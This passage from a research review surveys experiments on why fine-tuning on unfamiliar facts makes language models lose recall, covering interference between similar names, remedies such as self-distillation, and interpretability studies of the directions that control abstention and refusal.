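The regression predicts a loss of 3.4 points. In the experiment with half-and-half data, accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The regression therefore gets the size of the drop roughly right, though both of the accuracy levels it predicts are two to three points too low. Most importantly, the two coefficients nearly cancel, so each unknown example that a model learns lowers accuracy about as much as a known example raises it.

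The coefficients for the seven relations left out of training were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0, but followed the same pattern. Learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of companies it knew. The regression couldn't separate the effect of unknown facts from that of long training, because a model learns more of these facts the longer it trains. The deletion experiment addresses this problem, since models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence.

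### When a whole type of fact is new

The experiments above used one model and real facts, so the researchers had to estimate which facts the model already knew. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gained tighter control by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first further pre-trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of these people to teach it the facts. They used half of the 2,000 as known examples in fine-tuning and held back the other half for the test. The 1,000 people left out of pre-training supplied the unknown facts.

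The baseline model was trained on questions about all four attributes of known people. In each of four variants, all the questions about one attribute concerned unknown people.

| Unknown attribute | Baseline accuracy on that attribute | Accuracy after training on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

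*Results from Dang and colleagues. All the test questions concern people the model had already learned about.*

Accuracy on the other three attributes usually fell by less than three percentage points, and on real Wikidata questions it fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. The damage was no smaller in larger models. Qwen3 8B lost an average of 81% of its accuracy on the affected attribute, and Qwen2.5 32B lost 74%. With real facts in place of invented ones, the small model lost 37%.

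The distribution of unknown facts affected accuracy more than their overall share did. When Dang and colleagues replaced a growing fraction of one attribute's examples with unknown ones and kept the remaining known examples, accuracy declined slowly until most of the examples were unknown. When they removed the remaining known examples, accuracy dropped sharply even with only a few unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues spread their unknown facts evenly over the relations, so their linear relationship may not hold for training data in which unfamiliar facts cluster in one subject.

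Part of the loss may occur because a model with no known examples of an attribute gets no training in retrieving it. That would not explain why performance on real Wikidata questions also fell.

The two studies' results also differ on early stopping. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, one epoch cut accuracy on the affected attribute by 52%, whereas PaLM 2-S had lost little after five to ten. The smaller model had only recently learned the invented facts, and some of the test biographies had appeared in as few as five versions, so it may have forgotten them unusually easily. Either way, early stopping is not a dependable safeguard.

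### Two meanings of fabrication

Both studies measure lost recall, which they call hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer correctly after pre-training. Their definition covers both facts the model has lost and facts it still stores but fails to produce, and they did not try to separate the two. Dang and colleagues tested only facts that the model had already been trained on.

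A knowledge boundary concerns the opposite case, in which the model never had the fact and should say so. Unknown facts made up a third of the PaLM test questions. At early stopping, the model trained only on reliably known facts answered 0.6% of these questions correctly. It had seen no examples of declining to answer, so it presumably gave wrong answers to nearly all the rest. Adding unfamiliar facts to its training could hardly have raised its fabrication rate on these questions, which was already close to 100%. Leaving them out also didn't teach the model where its knowledge ended.

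Fine-tuning can therefore increase a model's errors without changing how it handles facts it already didn't know. Suppose a model knows 60 facts out of 100 and always answers. If fine-tuning makes it lose 20 of the 60, its errors rise from 40 to 60, but its behaviour on the 40 facts it didn't know before stays the same. The evidence supports step 4 well for the 20 lost facts, but step 5 is about the other 40.

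### Copying the answers to unfamiliar examples

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on facts that a model cannot recall. They hypothesise that a model can't work out the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns the single response that would do best across all of them. It would then give this "blind guess" to new unfamiliar questions.

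They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning one model on each of two training sets. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over the options A to D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

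A second experiment used open trivia questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three ways of labelling the training data. The model trained on the true answer for every example gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples increasingly gave that reply instead. For the third model, they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, and it said "I don't know" about equally often whether a question was familiar or not.

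The random control shows that not just any set of "I don't know" answers would work. It also implies that Llama 2 had some internal signal of which questions were unfamiliar, since their wording didn't indicate which ones it could answer. Fine-tuning could link that signal to a response, much as safety training links signs of harm to a refusal.

The same held when Kang and colleagues trained models with rewards in place of example answers. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. If declining also cost 3, guessing was the better policy, because a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time and scores on average

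$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

If declining carried no penalty, it scored better on average than guessing unless the model had at least a 60% chance of being right. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with the first scheme guessed more, and those trained with the second declined more. The models held the same facts under both schemes, so the difference came from how answers were scored.

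Under the 12-sample rule, a question that Llama 2 answered correctly five times out of 12 still counted as unfamiliar, so some of the "I don't know" labels taught it to withhold facts it could partly recall. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes wholly unfamiliar questions and that many questions in real use are only partly familiar.

### Training only on what the model knows

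Developers usually fine-tune on long answers that mix familiar and unfamiliar claims, rather than on bare trivia. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 prompts with human-written answers and adapted the answers to the knowledge of the base model Qwen 3 4B. Another language model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. Qwen answered every question twice. The researchers counted a claim as known if at least two of its questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.

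About 79% of the factual claims passed. The other model removed the rest and rewrote the answer around what remained, or replaced the answer with a statement that it couldn't answer if too little was left. In all, 302 answers became "I don't know" responses. One answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but the model deleted the claim because all ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%.

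Becker and colleagues then had the fine-tuned models write biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.2% after training on the rewritten answers. However, the model trained on the rewritten answers declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with four for the ordinary model, and the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. A popular factuality score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but it counts a declined biography as fully accurate, so the 252 declined biographies account for about 50 of the 76 points. The ordinary model had got most of those biographies wrong.

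A more controlled version of the experiment kept the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 "I don't know" responses, and varied only the share of known claims in the answers.

| Known share of factual claims in training answers | Biographies declined, of 500 | Biography claims supported | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

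*Results from Becker and colleagues for Qwen 3 4B.*

All three models had seen 302 examples of declining, yet one declined 214 times and another four times. Kang and colleagues' account explains this well. In the first data set, the answer was nearly always "I don't know" when the model knew few of the relevant facts. The other two also contained confident answers built on facts the model lacked, and these outnumbered the examples of declining. The effect was far from linear, since accuracy changed very little when the known claims fell from half of the total to none. The comparison covers one base model, and the answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter.

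The improvement came mostly from the model declining more often. On a balanced set of questions, half of which contained invented nouns, the model trained on rewritten answers declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the published precision figures imply that it also declined 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. Overall accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 65.9%, and accuracy on questions with false premises fell by about two points. Steering along a refusal direction similarly made models decline more often without making them much better at choosing when to decline.

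### What remains of step 5

Step 5 rests on two observations about training examples. The first is that an example containing a fact the model lacks teaches it to state things without a basis. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment supports this, but it also shows that changing the label can avoid the effect. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know".

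| Training labels, at early stopping | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36% | 22% | 41% |

*Shares of all test questions, calculated from Gekhman and colleagues' figures; rounded.*

Relabelling the unfamiliar questions removed about three fifths of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of right answers by seven percentage points. Because the same questions can teach a model the boundary of its knowledge, the harm from unfamiliar facts is a poor reason to think that this boundary is hard to teach.

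The evidence better supports the second observation, that an "I don't know" label is correct only for a model that lacks the fact. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models, which score answers during later training, to judge the facts in biographies. One learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, and the other from answers by Llama 2, the model to be trained. GPT-3.5's answers contained true claims that Llama 2 could not recognise, and the first reward model came to overrate unfamiliar claims. Training with it raised the share of true facts in Llama 2's biographies from 47% to 53%. Training instead with the second, whose data matched Llama 2's own limits, raised the share to 64%.

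Those limits also move during training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 31% of Qwen2's weakly known facts and 43% of Llama-3's rose to a higher category, although the training data contained none of them. A label that was right at the start could be wrong by the end, which is the problem Yona and colleagues raised. Only 3% of Qwen2's unknown facts and 8% of Llama-3's rose, so labels for these clearest cases should stay valid for longer.

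Neither observation depends on facts being spread across the weights, since these experiments would have come out the same if a model kept all its facts in one layer and learned to answer from them in the same way. The labels therefore support step 5 better than step 3 does, but they are only part of the difficulty. Becker and colleagues paid about $44 in fees to check and rewrite their 3,468 examples for Qwen. At that rate, a million examples would cost roughly $13,000, plus the computing needed to sample the base model's answers. They consider their current method too expensive to scale, but this would be a small sum for the developer of a leading model. Cost is a less plausible explanation for why their model declined many answerable questions.

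## Experiments on the cause: imitation, capacity or interference

Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it lose facts it could recall before, but the experiments that established this did not identify the cause. The cause matters because developers may be able to avoid the loss if it is a side effect of how they train the model, but not if the model has run out of storage.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compare three explanations:

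- **Imitation.** Every training example rewards the model for giving an answer, so it learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this idea in part to a 2023 lecture by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. They take it to predict that unfamiliar facts do similar harm whatever names appear in them.
- **Capacity.** New facts compete with old ones for limited storage. The loss should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of all kinds.
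- **Interference.** A model represents similar names with similar activations, so a change it makes for a new name also alters its answers about names that resemble it. The loss should then depend on the resemblance, and even a very large number of new facts should do little harm if their names are unlike any the model knows.

All three could operate at once, so evidence for one doesn't exclude some contribution from the others.

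### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the basic effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 questions that it reliably answered and 8,000 that it could not answer, then tested it on other well-known facts. The model learned the question format within two epochs, and test accuracy peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown answers, accuracy fell to 78%. A model trained only on the known questions finished at 95.8%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B finished 11 to 12 percentage points below versions of the same models trained without unknown facts.

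To separate the explanations, the researchers independently varied the number of new facts and how closely the place names resembled real ones. Each new fact stated which country a place was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random and worded the questions the same way throughout. The training sets ranged from a thousand to a million new facts.

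The model learned all the new facts in both conditions and still answered at least 90% of the familiar training questions correctly. But its accuracy on other well-known facts fell by 39 points from its peak after it learned a million name-like places. With identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every size.

The choice of answers made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, a million name-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers caused a drop of about 4.

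They also created two intermediate conditions by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with identifier-style pieces. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's activations for each type of place resembled those for real cities. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a name was a city.

| Type of invented place | Cosine with real cities | Probability of "city" from classifier | Loss after 10,000 new facts |
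|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

*Results from Kaplan and colleagues for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.*

The loss rose with resemblance at every step. In two smaller repeat measurements, the cosines gave the same order both times and the classifier only once, so the cosines are the better evidence.

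The capacity explanation was unlikely to account for a loss of this size in any case. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, storing the countries of a million places takes about 7.6 million bits, and this model could hold about 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. The new facts would fill only 0.25% of that capacity, so even a model that was already full should not have lost 39 points. The experiment also can't show what would happen if a training set approached the limit, because this one was far below it.

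The results show that new names do more harm when the model represents them much as it represents real ones, but not whether shared spelling or shared meaning produces the resemblance. Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap between names as semantic, but Bergadena shares pieces of spelling with real cities as well as looking like a city. The identifiers all begin with the same marker, which may make it unusually easy for a model to keep them apart from everything else.

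### Why overlap should cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified memory in which one matrix $W$ holds every fact. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, which is the activation that represents it. Each possible answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. Storing a fact adds the product of its answer vector and its key, so the whole memory is

$$W = \sum_x u_{a(x)}\,k_x^{\top}$$

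where $a(x)$ is the answer stored for $x$. When the model gets a question about $x$, it computes a score for each possible answer,

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

and gives the answer with the highest score.

Now suppose that the model trains on a new subject $j$ with the answer $a_j$. A training step raises the score of the right answer and lowers the others in proportion to the probabilities the model currently gives them. Its effect on the matrix is a rank-one change:

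$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_j^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by those probabilities. Multiplying this change by the key of an old subject $h$ shows what happens to the old fact:

$$\text{change in } s_y(h) = \eta\;\big[u_y \cdot (u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\big]\;\times\;(k_j \cdot k_h)$$

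The part in square brackets determines which answers gain and which lose. The last part is the overlap between the two keys, which equals their cosine if both have length one. If the overlap is zero, the old fact's scores don't change.

Take a case with only two possible answers, Italy and Greece, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. The model then learns that Bergadena is in Greece. Suppose that its key overlaps with Milan's by 0.8, that the model gives the two countries equal probability, and that $\eta = 1$. Then

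$$u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u = \tfrac12 u_{\text{Greece}} - \tfrac12 u_{\text{Italy}}$$

and the step adds $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ to Milan's score for Greece and takes 0.4 from its score for Italy. Milan now scores 0.6 for Italy and 0.4 for Greece, so the model still answers correctly. A second step of the same kind leaves 0.2 for Italy and 0.8 for Greece, and the model moves Milan to Greece. With an identifier whose key overlaps by only 0.1, each step shifts the scores by 0.05, and it would take more than ten steps to change the answer.

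In a large training set, new places belong to many countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel. Treating the answer vectors as random, Kaplan and colleagues show that the variance of the total effect is at most proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps,

$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} (k_j \cdot k_h)^2$$

where $M$ is the number of new facts. They then approximate the chance of forgetting as

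$$P(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $m_h$ is the margin by which the right answer originally beat its closest rival. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and their overlap, and decrease with the model's original confidence. The results on partly known facts fit this. Their accuracy fell by about 21 points in the small Qwen model, compared with 13 points for well-known facts when both losses are measured from before fine-tuning.

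The formula puts the four kinds of place in the right order, but it gets the order wrong when 10,000 name-like places are compared with a million identifiers. For the names, the measured cosine gives a sum of about $10{,}000 \times 0.71^2 \approx 5{,}000$. For the identifiers, it gives about $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.45^2 \approx 200{,}000$. The identifiers should therefore have caused the larger loss, but the loss was at most 4 points for the identifiers and 10.3 for the names. The raw cosine probably overstates the overlap that matters, perhaps because even unrelated activations share a large component. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their account predicts the order of effects, and this comparison suggests that it does so reliably only when the number of facts is fixed.

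The derivation also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, which can't be true of a million places and a couple of hundred countries. It treats the keys as fixed too, although the researchers' measurements show that they move. After training on 10,000 name-like places, the activations for the tested real places had drifted by about 11%, measured as one minus the cosine with their original values. With identifiers, the drift was about 5%, mostly in the first epoch, while the model was learning the question format. So the formula gives a good reason to expect overlap to matter, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

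### How new facts reach other answers

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar loss in a much smaller model, with 44 million parameters, trained from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on more new people made the drop worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped recall recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

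Further training did no such damage when it introduced no new people. In another run, the model had only partial knowledge of about 120,000 people because they appeared rarely in its training data. Fine-tuning on these people raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%, without a rapid loss elsewhere. A developer can therefore strengthen weak knowledge without the damage caused by adding new subjects.

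To find where the damage occurs, Zucchet and colleagues tracked the model's attention during fine-tuning and found that it barely changed. They then reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention, which supports the idea that the new facts disrupt associations in the MLP layers. The tiny network's keys were random vectors, so they had no meaning in common. But storing 8,192 keys in only 64 dimensions makes considerable chance overlap unavoidable, so it is hard to separate the effects of capacity and interference.

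Dang and colleagues obtained a different result for attention. In their experiments, training on unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in a question, and accuracy fell along with it. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' output substantially reduced the loss of accuracy for the affected attribute. The two studies used different models, training texts and measures of attention. Training could also damage both the stored associations and their retrieval. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgotten facts may still be in the weights but inaccessible to ordinary questions.

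Dang and colleagues also provide evidence on whether the damage depends on spelling or meaning. They trained a model on a reasoning task about unknown people, then tested it on variants of the task.

| Test task | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same task | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

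*Average losses reported by Dang and colleagues, compared with training on known people.*

Wording mattered far more than meaning in these tasks. They varied the text around a name rather than the name itself, but the result makes it more plausible that the name Bergadena causes harm partly through the pieces it shares with the names of real cities.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, looked at single pieces of new information. They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, each containing one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. One fanciful text ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. The researchers call this priming, and measure it by how much more probable the keyword becomes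 in answer to other prompts:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword})}$$

A keyword spread much more to prompts on its own theme than to prompts on other themes. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the damage is selective. But the score is a ratio, so a high score doesn't by itself mean the model has lost the right answer. A word that goes from one chance in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but is still very rare.

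The best predictor of priming was how improbable the keyword had been in its own text before training. Texts caused very little priming unless the keyword's probability was below about one in a thousand. This relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In a PaLM 2 model, it appeared after only three exposures to a text, spaced 20 training batches apart. It was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

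This seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the answers hardly mattered. But they used only facts the model didn't know, so the answers may all have been surprising. In their formula, a more surprising answer requires a larger total change to the scores, and the overlap determines which old facts that change affects. If this explained priming, a keyword should spread to other contexts as the model memorises its text. Sun and colleagues found this link in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and they say they still don't understand the mechanism.

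### Preventing the loss

If the loss comes from interference, a suitable training method might prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation, in which a model learns new material while staying close to an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one epoch on questions it could already answer, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on the full mixture of known and unknown facts, with an added penalty:

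$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the answers} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

The KL divergence is zero when the teacher and the model assign the same probabilities to every possible next token, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in the main experiments.

| Method | Accuracy on old facts | New facts learned |
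|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Shrinking all weights towards zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Keeping weights close to an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Protecting weights that seem important for known facts | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Low-rank update (rank 64) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | – |

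*Results from Kaplan and colleagues for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The old facts were not in the training data.*

Self-distillation reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Methods that restricted the weights helped much less. Based on the formula, this may be because limiting the size of a weight change doesn't control which keys it overlaps with, while the KL penalty acts directly on the scores of competing answers. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to all of them, but applying it to 76 random tokens did not help preserve the old facts.

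The success of self-distillation is weaker evidence about what causes the damage than about how to reduce it, because a penalty on changes to a model's outputs would limit many kinds of damage, whatever their cause. However, activations drifted by only about 5% under self-distillation, the same as with identifiers, which fits the interference account.

Training only the attention layers was a cruder way to protect the old facts, because the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. That would suit a developer who wants to teach a style of reply. But Kaplan and colleagues report that the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models still learned enough new facts to cause forgetting when all the attention weights were trained. To get the same protection, they had to train only one type of attention matrix.

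Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction data set in which facts appear only incidentally. Standard fine-tuning left accuracy on well-known facts 7.4 points below the highest value seen in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 points for attention-only training. Self-distillation did not make the model noticeably worse at following instructions. But even standard fine-tuning left accuracy only 2.6 points below where it had started, a loss of about six of the 229 facts tested.

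Other methods suggest that the loss is not specific to one training recipe. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then finished with a batch of known ones. When known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained on known facts alone, and higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. Sun and colleagues rewrote their most troublesome texts to lead up to the surprising keyword more gradually, which reduced median priming by 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Intervening on the weights can also be effective, at least against priming. When they discarded the largest 8% of the weight updates, median priming fell by 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still learned the text.

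Leaving unfamiliar facts out of the training data can reduce a model's accuracy on facts it only weakly encodes. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on well-known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from roughly 15–17% to 4–5%. When the training data also included unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed at about 14%. They suggest that the model had learned to retrieve only very well-known facts.

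### Facts the model never knew

Kaplan and colleagues, like Gekhman and colleagues, define hallucination as the loss of a correct answer, so their findings about the cause concern only lost recall. The imitation explanation is most plausible for questions that the model could never answer, since a habit of always answering does harm only on those questions. The experiment with invented places did not test them. A model trained on a million identifiers might keep almost all of its old facts and still be more likely to guess the country of an obscure village.

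For such questions, the copying that Kang and colleagues observed still supports the imitation explanation. Interference may explain most of the lost facts, and imitation much of the guessing.

Overlap could also contribute to guessing. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. The model gave too much probability to particular wrong answers, when, with no information about a person, it should have spread its probability over the possible answers according to how common they were. This began at about the time the model started learning facts about the people in its training data, during pre-training and before any fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. The simplified memory behaves the same way. If Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's by 0.8, Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy before the model has learned anything about that name. The model in the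 experiment was less confident about the unfamiliar people than about those in its training data, so it had some signal that could help it to decline.

Self-distillation would probably do little to reduce these guesses. The teacher in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment was trained only on questions with answers, with no examples of when to decline, so a student kept close to it should preserve its guesses along with its knowledge.

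Step 4 of the argument therefore holds for ordinary fine-tuning, but it describes a side effect that developers can largely prevent, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The experiments with invented places used only the smallest of these models, and nobody has shown that the same remedies work as well in the largest commercial models. Even so, it is hard to argue that truthfulness resists training because new facts destroy old ones. Fine-tuning can also erode refusal, and Asif and Amiri prevented much of that damage by protecting the refusal subspace. Careless training can therefore damage both behaviours, and targeted remedies can limit the damage.

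The link from step 3 to step 4 also needs restating, because facts can interfere without being spread through many layers. In the simplified memory, all the facts sit in one matrix, and they still interfere because they share its weights and their keys overlap.

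## Intervention experiments on abstention: whether "I don't know" also has a direction

A model may be able to abstain when it lacks a fact, even if the facts in its weights interfere with one another. Researchers can test abstention as they tested refusal, by adding and removing a direction. If a direction also controls abstention, the existence of a refusal direction can't explain why developers have had more trouble with missing facts than with harmful requests.

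### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues ran these tests on the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights and repeated them on Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

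They then recorded the activation at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to break it into features. For each feature $j$ and each type of name $t$, they compared how often the feature was active on unknown and known names:

$$s_{j,t} = f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{known}}$$

A feature active on 90% of unknown songs and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 for songs. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so a feature that scored high for songs but low for cities would rank low. They reversed the subtraction to find features for known names. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

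The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. In the smaller Gemma model, the top feature for known names responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the top feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were active more often, and those for known names less often, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

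In the steering tests, the chat models received 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the smaller Gemma model declined some of them. Adding the direction for unknown names made it decline nearly all of them, whatever the type of name, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream made it decline far fewer questions. Adding the direction for known names had only a slight effect overall, but it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown.

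So adding one direction can make this model abstain, and removing it makes the model abstain much less. Arditi and colleagues used the same two tests for refusal. The evidence from adding the direction is weaker here because the added vector was about twice as long as the activation. If the two are perpendicular, their sum has a cosine of $2/\sqrt5 \approx 0.89$ with the added vector, so the added vector dominates the original activation. Removal doesn't have this problem because it only takes away what the model itself writes along the direction. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, so it is unclear how well the result would hold in much larger models.

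The Gemma autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline. Google later included examples of declining in Gemma 2's fine-tuning data, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism, much as Kissane and colleagues found for refusal.

The signal for unknown names can make the model less likely to retrieve an answer, as well as more likely to decline. Some attention heads normally carry facts from a name to the end of the question, and in the smaller Gemma model they attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the direction for unknown names to the activation of a known name also reduced these heads' attention to that name.

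### A default that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model by replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million features, and traced which features contributed to a given output. They tested the resulting explanations by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

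The model answered "pickleball" when given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format. In the chat format, it apologised and said it had no definite record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. These features received input from features that are active on almost any chat prompt and from features for unfamiliar names. Abstention therefore appears to be the default in this model.

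When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". To test this suppression, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, chess in one case. Weakening the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical".

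Refusal is organised differently in the same model. Features for particular dangers feed into more general features for harmful requests, which promote a refusal. The researchers suggest that pre-training teaches the model many separate categories of harm and that fine-tuning connects them. The model therefore refuses a request only if it detects harm, so it complies when it misses the signs. With factual questions, it abstains unless it detects something familiar, and may abstain unnecessarily when it fails to recognise a name. To fabricate an answer, it has to make the opposite mistake and register a question as familiar although it lacks the fact.

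Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They had to intervene strongly, relative to the features' normal activity, to get interesting effects. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, although a similar intervention had worked in Gemma for a famous player. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to control abstention, at least in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

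### Harm, ambiguity and missing knowledge compared

The most direct way to compare refusal and abstention is to extract a direction for each by the same method. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) did this in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* for harmful requests, questions about unknown things and ambiguous questions. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, and also tested Llama-3.2-3B.

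Earlier studies usually took harmful and harmless requests from different data sets, so the direction they found could reflect incidental differences in wording. Itai and colleagues instead changed only the part of each sentence that should make the model decline. In "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?", they replaced the title with *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. They changed a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock to one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. They made a question about the release date of the 2006 film *Casino Royale* ambiguous by removing the year.

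They computed each direction from 64 pairs and rescaled it to length one. They added or subtracted 16 times that vector at each layer in turn, and tested the model on 128 other pairs per cause. The interventions worked best in the middle layers. Subtracting a direction made Qwen decline less often for all three causes. Adding one made it decline more of the ambiguous and unknown questions, but could not increase refusals of harmful requests because Qwen already refused them all. Adding the directions also made it decline more of the questions it should have answered, the same side effect that Joad and colleagues found with 11 kinds of refusal. Directions from unmatched data sets had a weaker effect than the matched ones, and random vectors had no clear effect.

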